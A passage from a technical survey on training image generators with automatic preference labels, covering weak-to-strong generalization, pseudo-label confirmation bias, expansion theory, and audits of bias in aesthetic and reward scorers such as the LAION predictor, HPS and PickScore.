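| Professional photographs (HPDv3) | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| Popular AI-generated images from Civitai | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

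Civitai is a website where users share and react to AI-generated pictures. Using its most popular images as winners gave better results on every measure than using photographs, so a winning image doesn't have to be real, and being liked by many people helps more. Changing the losers made much less difference. When SD1.5 generated the losers from the captions alone, PickScore was 21.05, almost the same as with redrawn photographs.

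Choosing 512 photographs from 25,096 can also convey as much information as 3,600 yes-or-no answers, because there are about $2^{3600}$ possible sets. People supplied most of that information earlier and for other purposes, when they took photographs, curated a platform or chose images in the Pick-a-Pic app. PickScore then applied those choices automatically. Training on the photographs without any of the three filters gave an ImageReward score of 0.22, compared with 0.38 with the filters and 0.16 for the original SD1.5.

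The choice of references also determines the style. When Mao and colleagues gave the DINO discriminator a set of anime pictures, SD3's images turned into anime, and when they used a science-fiction set, the images took on a science-fiction look. DINO's features made both styles detectable but didn't favour either. A single reference set pushes everyone's images toward the same style, so users who want different styles from the same prompt would need different sets or explicit instructions.

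The same applies to who appears in the pictures. Suppose 80% of the reference images of doctors show men, while the generator currently shows men 60% of the time. A male doctor is then more typical of the references than of the generator's output. If DINO features reveal this difference, the discriminator can use it, and the reward pushes the generator to show more men. Photographs of real doctors might contain the same imbalance. The training signal does not distinguish an imbalance that people would want to correct from a visual defect such as smeared fur.

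Self-supervised signals are even less suited to teaching a generator which content is permitted. When a training pair ranks a sharp photograph of a violent attack above a damaged copy, it teaches the generator to draw the attack more convincingly. A developer can remove such photographs from the reference set, but the effect depends on what the generator produces during training. If it often produces violent images, a discriminator may learn to penalise them. If the training prompts never lead to violent images, the discriminator has none to penalise, and the generator learns no rule for a later prompt that asks for one.

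Small reference sets make some of these problems easier to manage. In their test, Mao and colleagues got the same DINO similarity with 200 reference images as with the full set, although they don't report human ratings for the smaller set. A person could inspect 200 images in less than an hour and correct the share of women among the doctors, but someone would still have to decide what that share should be.

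## When a student model corrects its teacher's errors and when it copies them

Scorers, vision-language models and assumptions about which image is better all produce some wrong training labels. The harm they do depends on where they occur as well as how many there are.

Suppose two annotator models each agree with people on 80% of image pairs. The random annotator makes its mistakes at random. The night annotator is right about every daytime scene and wrong about every night scene, and night scenes make up 20% of the pairs.

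For pairs of some kind, let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers $x^1$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the annotator reverses the person's choice. The annotator's label then favours $x^1$ with probability

$$p' = (1 - \varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1 - p) = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon$$

The random annotator has $\varepsilon = 0.2$ for every pair, so $p' = 0.6p + 0.2$. If 90% of people prefer an image, it gets 74% of the labels, and if 60% prefer it, it gets 56%. The preferred image stays the same, but the margin that a student learns shrinks, from 2.20 to 1.05 in the 90% case. Training needs about $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many pairs to identify the winner as reliably as with human labels. With enough pairs, the student can pick winners as well as if people had labelled them all.

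For the night annotator, $\varepsilon$ is 0 by day and 1 at night, so $p' = 1 - p$ for night scenes. A night image that 90% of people prefer gets 10% of the labels, and the student learns a margin of −2.20. Training on more of these pairs only makes the student more confident in the wrong answer.

The 80% agreement rate that Qwen achieved in the DeDPO experiments therefore doesn't predict by itself whether a student will correct its teacher's errors or copy them. That depends on the teacher's error rate within each kind of pair that the student can tell apart. Wherever that rate is above 50%, the student learns the reverse of the correct preference.

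The student's features determine which kinds of image it can tell apart. Suppose people always prefer the sharper image, day and night. The night annotator's labels favour the sharper image in 80% of all pairs, but mostly favour the blurrier one in night scenes. A student whose features don't separate night from day learns to prefer the sharper image everywhere, which is correct. A student whose features do separate them can fit the labels better by reversing the rule at night, so more detailed features can make a student worse.

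Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a student corrects its teacher's errors or copies them in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study of strong models trained on weaker models' labels. In this test, the teacher and student were both linear classifiers using features that a language model computes for science questions. The teacher used only some of the features, learned from 10,000 examples and labelled about 13,000 more. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra ones. It ended up hardly more accurate than the teacher, and it matched the teacher's labels more often than those labels were correct.

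Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped some of the true labels until they were only as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third test, they added random flips to the labels of a teacher with 300 features. The student was almost as accurate as the teacher's labels had been before the flips, so it had corrected the random errors and copied the systematic ones.

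### Confirmation bias and scarce labels

In self-training, the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, so its errors are easy for the student to fit. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained a network on labelled photographs for ten passes, then used its predicted probabilities as pseudo-labels for the unlabelled ones and updated these after every further pass. On CIFAR-10, this led to clear confirmation bias, and the network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose sharply during training.

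One of their remedies is mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$x = \delta x_p + (1 - \delta)\, x_q, \qquad y = \delta y_p + (1 - \delta)\, y_q$$

Here $\delta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% dog photograph gets the label 70% cat and 30% dog, which discourages extremely confident predictions.

Arazo and colleagues' other remedy is to set a minimum number of labelled photographs in every batch. With 500 labelled photographs in CIFAR-10 and batches of 100, a batch contains only about one labelled photograph on average. They raised this to at least 16 by repeating the labelled photographs more often. The table shows error rates on held-out photographs.

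| Training on CIFAR-10 | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both remedies | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The remedies matter much more when labels are scarce. More repetition did not always help, since the error rate for 500 labels rose again to 19.4% with 64 labelled images per batch. Results also depended on the network. A different architecture still had an error rate of 29.5% with both remedies, and it needed dropout and random colour changes to reach 10.9%.

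A developer can easily set a minimum number of human-labelled preference pairs per batch. Mixup is harder to apply to preference pairs, because a blend of two pictures looks like a double exposure, and the blended label is no longer a guess about what people would prefer. When training a small head on frozen features, a developer could blend the feature differences between pairs instead, but Arazo and colleagues didn't test this.

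Confirmation bias can also worsen abruptly as the number of labels falls. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) ran FlexMatch, a relative of FixMatch, on "two moons", a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per crescent, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the model corrected few of its wrong pseudo-labels.

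That timing suggests improving the pseudo-labels early. Wen and colleagues grouped the points with a clustering algorithm, gave each cluster the label of its labelled members, and added these labels to the model's own for five passes. This helped more at the start of training than later. For photographs, they used self-supervised features to spread the few human labels to other images, because clustering raw pixels would not work. Across four image datasets, the full method, which also selects the images for people to label, beat its baseline by an average of 7% and took about a third of the training time.

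Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, a different group from the one behind DeDPO, correct the teacher throughout training. The student takes one step on the teacher's pseudo-labels. The teacher then adjusts its weights to produce labels that would have made that step more useful for the human-labelled images. With $\theta_T$ for the teacher's weights, $\theta_S$ for the student's and $\eta$ for the step size, the teacher minimises

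$$L_{\text{labelled}}\big(\theta_S - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_S} L_{\text{pseudo}}(\theta_T, \theta_S)\big)$$

They also tested the methods on the two moons dataset, with 2,000 points and six human labels. In a typical run, ordinary pseudo-labelling started from a bad classifier and ended up misclassifying half the points, including some labelled ones. The feedback method found the correct boundary much more often. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, it reached 73.9% accuracy. The semi-supervised method they used to help train the teacher reached 68.1% on its own, and training on every label gave 76.9%.

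### The expansion condition

These experiments don't explain why a student can improve on its teacher, since the pseudo-labels contain no new human information. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives one explanation. If wrongly labelled images have many correctly labelled neighbours, a student that gives neighbouring images the same label can't fit the wrong labels without also mislabelling those neighbours.

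Let $\mathcal{B}(x)$ contain the altered copies of image $x$, such as shifted or recoloured versions, and everything within a small distance of them. Two images are neighbours if these sets overlap. Write $\mathcal{N}(V)$ for a set of images $V$ together with all its neighbours, and $P_i$ for the distribution of images in category $i$. The category satisfies $(a, c)$-expansion if

$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\} \quad \text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a$$

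Every small set of images becomes at least $c$ times as large, or fills the whole category, once its neighbours are added.

The theory also assumes that images from different categories are rarely neighbours. For a classifier $G$, let $R(G)$ be the share of images that have at least one altered copy to which $G$ gives a different category from the original. The assumption is that $R(G)$ is at most a small number $\mu$ when $G$ assigns each image its true category.

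Wei and colleagues then study a student that balances agreement with the pseudo-labels against consistent treatment of altered copies, much as FixMatch does. With $D(G)$ for the share of images on which the student disagrees with the teacher, it minimises

$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\, D(G) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\, R(G) - \text{Err}(\text{teacher})$$

and its own error is then at most

$$\text{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\, \text{Err}(\text{teacher}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\, \mu$$

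The teacher must mislabel less than a third of each category, and sets no larger than its set of mistakes must expand by a factor of more than 3. The $c$ in the bound is the smaller of this expansion factor and one divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any category.

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of every category, small sets expand sixfold and $\mu$ is 0.5%. Then $c = 6$, and the student's error is at most $0.4 \times 10\% + 2.4 \times 0.5\% = 5.2\%$. If $c$ were 3, the teacher's error would be multiplied by 1, and the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

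### A graph of ten photographs

Suppose ten photographs show a statue from evenly spaced points on a circle around it, and each photograph's neighbours are the three nearest on either side. People would call all ten acceptable, but the teacher labels two adjacent ones unacceptable. One photograph and its neighbours total seven, and any two photographs and their neighbours total at least eight. Sets of one or two photographs therefore expand at least fourfold, so $c = 4$.

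A student that calls all ten photographs acceptable disagrees with 20% of the labels but gives all neighbours the same label, so its objective is $\tfrac{5}{3} \times 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.13$. A student that copies the teacher disagrees with none of the labels, but where an "acceptable" and an "unacceptable" photograph share an altered copy, the student's label for that copy can match only one of them. At least two of the ten photographs are therefore inconsistent, and the objective is at least $\tfrac{8}{3} \times 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.33$. Training favours the student that corrects the teacher, because its objective is lower. The bound allows an error of 13%, or one photograph in ten, but here the best student makes no mistakes.

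Now suppose the two mislabelled photographs are night shots and are neighbours only of each other. The student can copy every one of the teacher's labels and still treat all neighbours alike, so correcting the two labels would only add disagreements with the teacher. The pair has no neighbours outside itself, so it doesn't expand and the theorem doesn't apply. The night annotator's mistakes have this structure if the altered copies never turn night into day.

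The same graph applies to photographs the teacher leaves unlabelled. If the teacher skips three photographs on the circle, their neighbours still have labels, so a consistent student gets these three right. But if it skips the isolated night photographs, training does not determine how the student labels them.

### Correction and coverage

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives separate bounds for two effects. It uses "pseudo-label correction" for when a student is more accurate than its teacher on the images the teacher labelled, and "coverage expansion" for when the student also does well on the images the teacher skipped.

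Consider one true category. Let $S$ be its images with pseudo-labels, $T$ its images without them, and $\alpha$ the share of wrong labels in $S$. For two sets $A$ and $B$, $(c, q)$-expansion requires that

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B) \quad \text{for every } U \subset B \text{ with } P(U \mid B) > q$$

For correction, $B$ contains the correctly labelled images and $A$ the wrongly labelled ones. Any sizeable share of the correct images must then have neighbours among a comparable share of the wrong ones. Let $d$ be the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher on $S$, and let $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ be the shares of each set for which the student gives some neighbour a different label. If the student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well and rarely separates neighbours, the bounds are

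$$\text{Err}_S \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\,\rho_S$$

$$\text{Err}_T \le \max\left(q,\; \frac{d - c\alpha}{c\,(1 - 2\alpha)}\right) + \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{1 - 2\alpha}\right)\rho_T$$

The second bound requires the skipped images to have enough neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled images. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of $S$, with $c = 1$, $q = 0.02$, $d = 0.12$ and both $\rho$ values at 0.01, the student's error is at most 7.3% on the labelled images and 3.6% on the skipped ones. Without expansion, the only guarantee for $S$ would be an error of at most $d + \alpha$, or 22%.

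Wei and colleagues assume that every small set of images expands, but Lang and colleagues assume this only for sets that the student could get right or wrong together, so their theory takes the student's features into account. They also extend the bounds to students that usually, but not always, give neighbouring images the same label.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", labelled it negative if "incredible" appeared less often, and skipped it if the counts were equal. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly. Their student was instead a linear classifier trained on pretrained sentence features, and they treated paraphrases of a review as its neighbours. The table shows the student's worst error over five runs.

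| True category | Estimated expansion | Teacher's error | Bound for the student | Student's error | Student's error on skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews, where expansion was stronger, and did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones. A tighter version of the bound predicted both outcomes. This result is encouraging but covers only two categories. Lang and colleagues also estimated the expansion with a heuristic, because calculating it exactly is impractical.

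Wei and colleagues looked for expansion in images generated by BigGAN. When they searched all the images it could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified ones. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. The theory therefore concerns all possible images, so a developer can't test it just by measuring distances in a training set.

Preferences fit the theory less well than categories do. It assumes every example has one correct label, but people often split 60 to 40 over a pair of images. Its separation condition is also harder to meet. When two images are nearly equally good, a small change can reverse the preference, so many pairs have neighbours with the opposite label. At $c = 6$, a $\mu$ of 10% would add 24 points to Wei and colleagues' bound. Stronger alterations increase $c$ by giving each pair more neighbours, but they also increase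 $\mu$. The theory therefore explains how correction can happen but doesn't guarantee it for preference labels.

### AlexNet as a teacher for DINO

Burns and colleagues also tested error correction on photographs. Their teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They trained linear classifiers on frozen DINO features to predict those labels, then tested them on the other 10,000 photographs. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on the true labels, which gives a ceiling for each student's accuracy.

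Their main measure is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

| Student's features | Teacher | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Ceiling with true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

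Both students were more accurate than their teacher, AlexNet, even though more than two fifths of AlexNet's answers were wrong. The student using the larger ViT-B/8 network was the more accurate of the two, but it closed a smaller share of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy its own features could reach with true labels. Its share was smaller because ViT-B/8 features could reach a much higher accuracy with true labels, 10.7 points above the student's.

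Self-supervised features suit this test because DINO saw no category labels in pretraining. Language models, by contrast, learn from human text that may contain explanations and answers for the task the weak teacher is meant to teach, which Burns and colleagues call "pretraining leakage". If a student with leaked answers beats its teacher, it may be recalling what people wrote. DINO's features may make categories easy to separate, but the names of the categories had to come from AlexNet's labels.

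The experiment doesn't measure savings in human labels, since AlexNet learned from a large human-labelled collection. It also concerns object categories, where self-supervised features tend to form clusters. In the study's language experiments, strong models typically recovered about half the gap on standard tasks but did particularly poorly on reward modelling, which is closer to predicting people's choices between images.

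### Weak-to-strong transfer between image generators

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, published in 2026 by Xie, Zhang and Gong, moves alignment from a small generator to a large one without any pseudo-labels. Their method, AlignGraft, works with flow models, close relatives of diffusion models. At each step, a flow model predicts a velocity, which is the direction between the clean image and the noise. AlignGraft needs a small model from before and after reward training, with velocities $v_s$ and $v_s^{\text{RL}}$. While the large model makes an image, AlignGraft adds the difference to its velocity $v_l$:

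$$v_l^{*} = v_l + w\,\big(v_s^{\text{RL}} - v_s\big)$$

The number $w$ sets the strength of the change. If training raised one component of the small model's velocity from 0.40 to 0.45 and the large model predicts 0.42, then $w = 2$ raises the large model's value to 0.52. The large model's weights stay the same.

Xie and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which had been trained with a reward based on GenEval, to steer the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

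| GenEval score | Overall | Counting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before training | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Small model, after training | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Large model alone | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Large model with AlignGraft | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The large model gained nearly as much as the small one but didn't overtake it overall. When the small model had trained on a different reward, PickScore, the steered large model did overtake it, scoring 0.336 on HPS v2.1 compared with 0.332 for the small model and 0.307 for the large model alone. The method also transferred 70% of the HPS v2.1 gain between two FLUX generators of equal size.

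The formula also suggests which errors transfer. Weaknesses that the small model had both before and after training largely cancel in the subtraction, so AlignGraft can avoid passing them to the large model. But if the reward wrongly favoured one kind of image, training moved the small model towards it, and that movement remains in the difference, so the large model can copy the reward's mistake. This is an inference from the formula. Xie and colleagues didn't test a deliberately faulty reward.

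Automatic evaluators produced all these scores, and the GenEval result uses the same test that supplied the reward. The comparisons do not include a large model trained directly on the reward, so the share of the possible gain that AlignGraft recovers is unknown. The method works only for models that share a latent space, and scores on most rewards fell when $w$ was too high.

### When copying is likely

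A student is more likely to copy errors that follow a direction its features represent well. The direct evidence comes from language experiments by Burns and colleagues, some of which used linear classifiers. In a more extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into every question, which made copying trivial. The student recovered only 0.2% of the performance gap on average, compared with about 20% without the hint.

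For image preferences, this is an inference from theory. If an annotator always favours saturated colours, a student whose features record colour precisely can easily learn the error, but a student with DINO features may not, because those features may hold little colour information.

Copying is also more likely when the teacher and student share their pretraining. Both models then tend to represent the same images as similar, so the teacher's mistakes form patterns that the student can represent. In the science-question test, the teacher's features were a subset of the student's, and the student barely improved on the teacher. Zhang and colleagues' classification results also support this, because combined votes from CLIP and DINOv2 gave better pseudo-labels than a single model's own predictions. But different pretraining doesn't guarantee correction, since DINOv2 got worse in the AligNet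 experiments when it learned from an unaligned SigLIP teacher. No experiment described here tests image preferences while varying only whether the teacher and student share pretraining.

Confidence thresholds can make a student copy errors by removing rare cases from training. Suppose a pool has 9,500 day pairs and 500 night pairs, and the annotator is confident about 60% of the day pairs and 10% of the night pairs. Training then keeps 5,700 day pairs and 50 night pairs, so the share of night pairs falls from 5% to under 1%. The student has little evidence about night scenes and may apply the rule for day scenes to them. The threshold also keeps any of those 50 pairs that the annotator confidently mislabelled. Semi-DPO sets its thresholds separately for each band of timesteps, which doesn't prevent this loss of rare subjects.

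The effect on rare images is an inference from Lang and colleagues' coverage theory, in which skipped cases need labelled neighbours. Burns and colleagues provide related evidence from language and chess. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples the teacher was most confident about helped when the teacher's labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. In chess, models trained only on correct solutions to easy puzzles did no better on hard puzzles than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Leaving out difficult cases can therefore limit a student even when all its labels are correct.

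Errors can also survive when the human-labelled data don't cover the cases where they occur. If no labelled pair shows a night scene, DeDPO's correction contains no direct information about the annotator's mistakes on night scenes. The teacher in *Meta Pseudo Labels* has the same limitation, because its feedback comes only from labelled images. This too is an inference from how the methods work. Wen and colleagues report that the gap between the labelled and unlabelled distributions widens as labels become scarcer.

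Choosing the labelled pairs at random prevents systematic gaps, but the sample can still miss some kinds of pair by chance. If a kind makes up 2% of the pool, a random sample of 100 pairs has about a 13% chance of containing no examples of it. If it makes up 0.1%, the chance is about 29% even with 1,250 pairs. A developer who already suspects a problem with night scenes can have people label extra ones, then reweight the labelled set to match the pool.

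## How a biased scorer changes the images a model produces

A scorer's errors influence a generator through reward training, in which the generator learns to make images that score highly, or through filtering, in which the scorer selects the generator's training images. Either way, a bias that hardly affects the scorer's accuracy can greatly change the images the generator produces.

### Reward training multiplies the odds

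As in DPO's derivation, the generator that maximizes expected score under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each image's old probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the image's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a scorer adds a bonus of $\delta$ to every picture with an orange tint and otherwise scores tinted and untinted pictures alike. If a share $\pi$ of the generator's pictures had the tint before training and a share $\pi^*$ has it afterwards, then

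$$\frac{\pi^*}{1 - \pi^*} = e^{\delta/\beta}\, \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

With a bonus of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A generator that used the tint in 30% of its pictures now uses it in about 76%. The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of tinted pictures, from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 54% |
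| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 96% |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a bonus of 0.2 gives a tinted picture a 55% chance of beating an equally good untinted one. A test of the scorer's accuracy on pairs would barely detect this bias.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent the shift, because it applies to a gain from bias in the same way as to any other gain. At $\beta = 0.1$, moving from 30% to 76% raises the average score by 0.092 and the penalty by 0.045, so the training objective still increases.

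Errors unrelated to the tint multiply both groups by the same average factor, so the groups' shares don't change. But a kind of picture can also become more common because its scores vary more. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ is $e^{\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, if two groups have the same mean but standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.10, the odds of the more variable group grow by a factor of 1.9.

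### Filtering enlarges small differences

A filter keeps every image that scores above a threshold. Suppose two kinds of image have normally distributed scores with means of 5.5 and 5.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 5.5, 50% of the first kind and 58% of the second pass. With a threshold of 6.5, only 2.3% and 3.6% pass, so the second kind is almost 1.6 times as likely to pass as the first. If the second kind made up 30% of the pool, it makes up 40% of the filtered set at that higher threshold.

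The ratio grows as the threshold rises. The spread of scores also affects how often a kind of picture passes. One with a mean score of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 passes a threshold of 6.5 4.8% of the time, about twice as often as one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5.

### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

One such filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, helped select the training data for the first Stable Diffusion models. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on three image collections and reconstructed its history from public records.

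The predictor is a small head on CLIP features. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it to score its collection of 5.86 billion captioned images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5 and became the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset. Raising the cutoff to 6.5 leaves about 625,000 images, and researchers often fine-tune generators on that subset.

The predictor learned from 428,632 images that people had rated from 1 to 10. They came from three sources:

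| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Who gave the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography competition site, 2002 to 2012 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts who volunteered for LAION |

Fifty people gave 87.4% of the ratings in the second dataset, and its participants were largely Western, according to its documentation. Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor alone. He said in a video that he chose the network by looking at its results and weighted the datasets according to his "subjective taste".

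Competition members judged each photograph against others on a set theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. A model trained on those scores may therefore treat a dark mood as poor quality. Averaging the votes also discarded disagreement, which was greatest for unconventional photographs.

To see what the 6.5 cut favours, Taylor and colleagues compared how often a term appears in captions above the cut with how often chance would predict:

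$$\text{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{term} \mid \text{score} \ge 6.5)}{P(\text{term})}$$

A positive value means that the filter favours pictures with that term in their captions. "Woman" or "women" had the highest value of the identity terms tested and appeared in 15,706 captions above the cut. Captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common above the cut than expected by chance. The filter favoured mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians over those of Jews and Muslims, and mentions of Asian or African people over those of Latino or European people.

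Captions are an imperfect guide to what pictures show. Taylor and colleagues point out that people rarely write that someone in a photograph is white. Their search for "white" would also match a caption about white roses. The predictor doesn't take the caption as input, so the results describe the kind of picture that tends to accompany a word. If pictures captioned "woman" more often have studio lighting, a predictor that scores studio lighting higher would produce part of the same pattern.

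The second collection was 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Scored at least 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Costume Institute | 8,124 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
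| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western and Japanese art most highly. Sixty of the 177 works are Japanese woodblock prints, mostly by Hokusai and Hiroshige. The medium probably explains part of the difference between departments, since much of the Greek and Roman collection is objects and the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures. A department's median score is a poor guide to how many of its works pass the filter. Asian Art and the Costume Institute have almost equal medians, but Asian Art has 60 works above the cut and the Costume Institute has none.

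On WikiArt, a collection of mostly modern Western paintings, 11.7% of cityscapes passed, compared with 4.9% of portraits and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. The median cityscape scored only 0.07 higher than the median portrait. Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who painted French street scenes, had 376 works pass between them, while Picasso had one out of 762.

This audit measures what the predictor selects. Taylor and colleagues did not compare images from generators trained on filtered and unfiltered data, so the size of the effect on a generator's output is unknown. No one retrained the predictor on other people's ratings either, so the raters' backgrounds are a plausible but untested explanation for its bias.

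### A pixel-level audit of the same predictor

In an August 2026 audit, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu tested the LAION predictor, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 by altering individual pictures. Xu took photographs of 210 real faces and made the skin lighter or darker in six steps, leaving the rest of each picture unchanged. A second set used 54 images generated by SDXL.

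The LAION predictor gave higher scores to generated faces with darker skin. Choosing the highest-scoring of four images shifted the average skin tone by 26 degrees on a dermatological scale, about one skin type out of the standard six. That shift disappeared on real photographs, where the unaltered photograph scored near the top and both lightening and darkening lowered the score. Xu concludes that the predictor mainly rewards fidelity to the original picture.

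To check this, Xu applied the same lightness change to everything except the skin, and the penalty was about the same size. Blurring the pictures lowered the LAION predictor's score about six times as much as changing the skin did. The fidelity explanation fits the LAION predictor on every alteration tested and PickScore on most, although PickScore gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores. It doesn't fit ImageReward or HPSv2.

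The two audits barely conflict. Xu writes that the experiment neither supports nor contests the findings on captions, museum art or the raters. Both audits suggest that the LAION predictor responds to photographic realism. That preference can still filter out some groups more than others if pictures of some groups look more like competition photographs.

Xu's design also can't detect the bias that matters most for a filter, a fixed difference in scores between groups. It compares each photograph only with altered copies of itself, so any fixed difference between people cancels out. If the predictor scored every photograph of one group half a point lower, the test wouldn't detect it, but far fewer of that group's photographs would pass a cutoff of 6.5. The audit does challenge reliance on generated test images, because the same scorer gave opposite results on generated and real faces.

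### From raters to scorers to generated faces

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) traced one bias from human raters, through the models that score images, to the images a generator produces.

Forty-seven people first ranked sets of four faces, all described as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. People tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when the analysis included only the real photographs. The effect was smaller but remained when the instructions specified "image fidelity/quality" instead of aesthetic preference.

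They also edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how each edit changed the scores. Of these attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five preference models (0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS). Its correlation for ImageReward was 0.30. Results from edited faces are open to Xu's objection, but HPSv3's scores also had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels on two sets of real photographs.

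The LAION predictor had no such pattern. Mannering and colleagues wrongly call it a control that was not shaped by human preference data, because it was trained on human ratings. The difference still suggests that the bias depends on what people rate and how they are asked.

Fine-tuning passed the scorer's bias on to the generator. After three rounds of fine-tuning on HPSv2.1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced faces that were more attractive, younger and more often female. In another test, a program adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For one generator, the average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, even though the images now contradicted the prompt.

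Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used the same noise adjustment, ReNO, to look for shifts in race and sexual content. For prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", they searched for starting noise that produced a person from a given group, then optimised the noise to raise the image's score. Among people first classified as non-White, 89.2% were classified as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Running the optimisation in reverse mostly preserved the original classification, so changing the noise does not by itself explain the result.

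PickScore made pictures more sexual. The share that a separate classifier flagged as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for pictures of women and 7 for pictures of men.

ReNO leaves the generator's weights fixed, so these figures show the direction in which a scorer pushes individual images, not what a fine-tuned generator would produce. Abdel Magid and colleagues also used CLIP features to classify race, so their race labels may share some errors with HPS, which is a retrained CLIP.

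Once a developer knows about a bias, they can subtract it. Mannering and colleagues fit a corrected score $\hat S = S + b_0 A + b_1$, where $A$ is a face's predicted attractiveness. The two numbers $b_0$ and $b_1$ minimise

$$\|S - \hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$$

The first term keeps the scores close to the originals, and the second, the mutual information between attractiveness and the score, is zero when the two are independent. Fitting the correction on 1,000 images reduced the correlation between HPSv3 and attractiveness on Stable Diffusion 3.5's images from 0.33 to 0.09. The test covered scores on finished images, so it doesn't show how a generator trained on the corrected score would behave. The method also needs someone to name the bias and supply a model that measures it.

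### Rising scores and worse pictures

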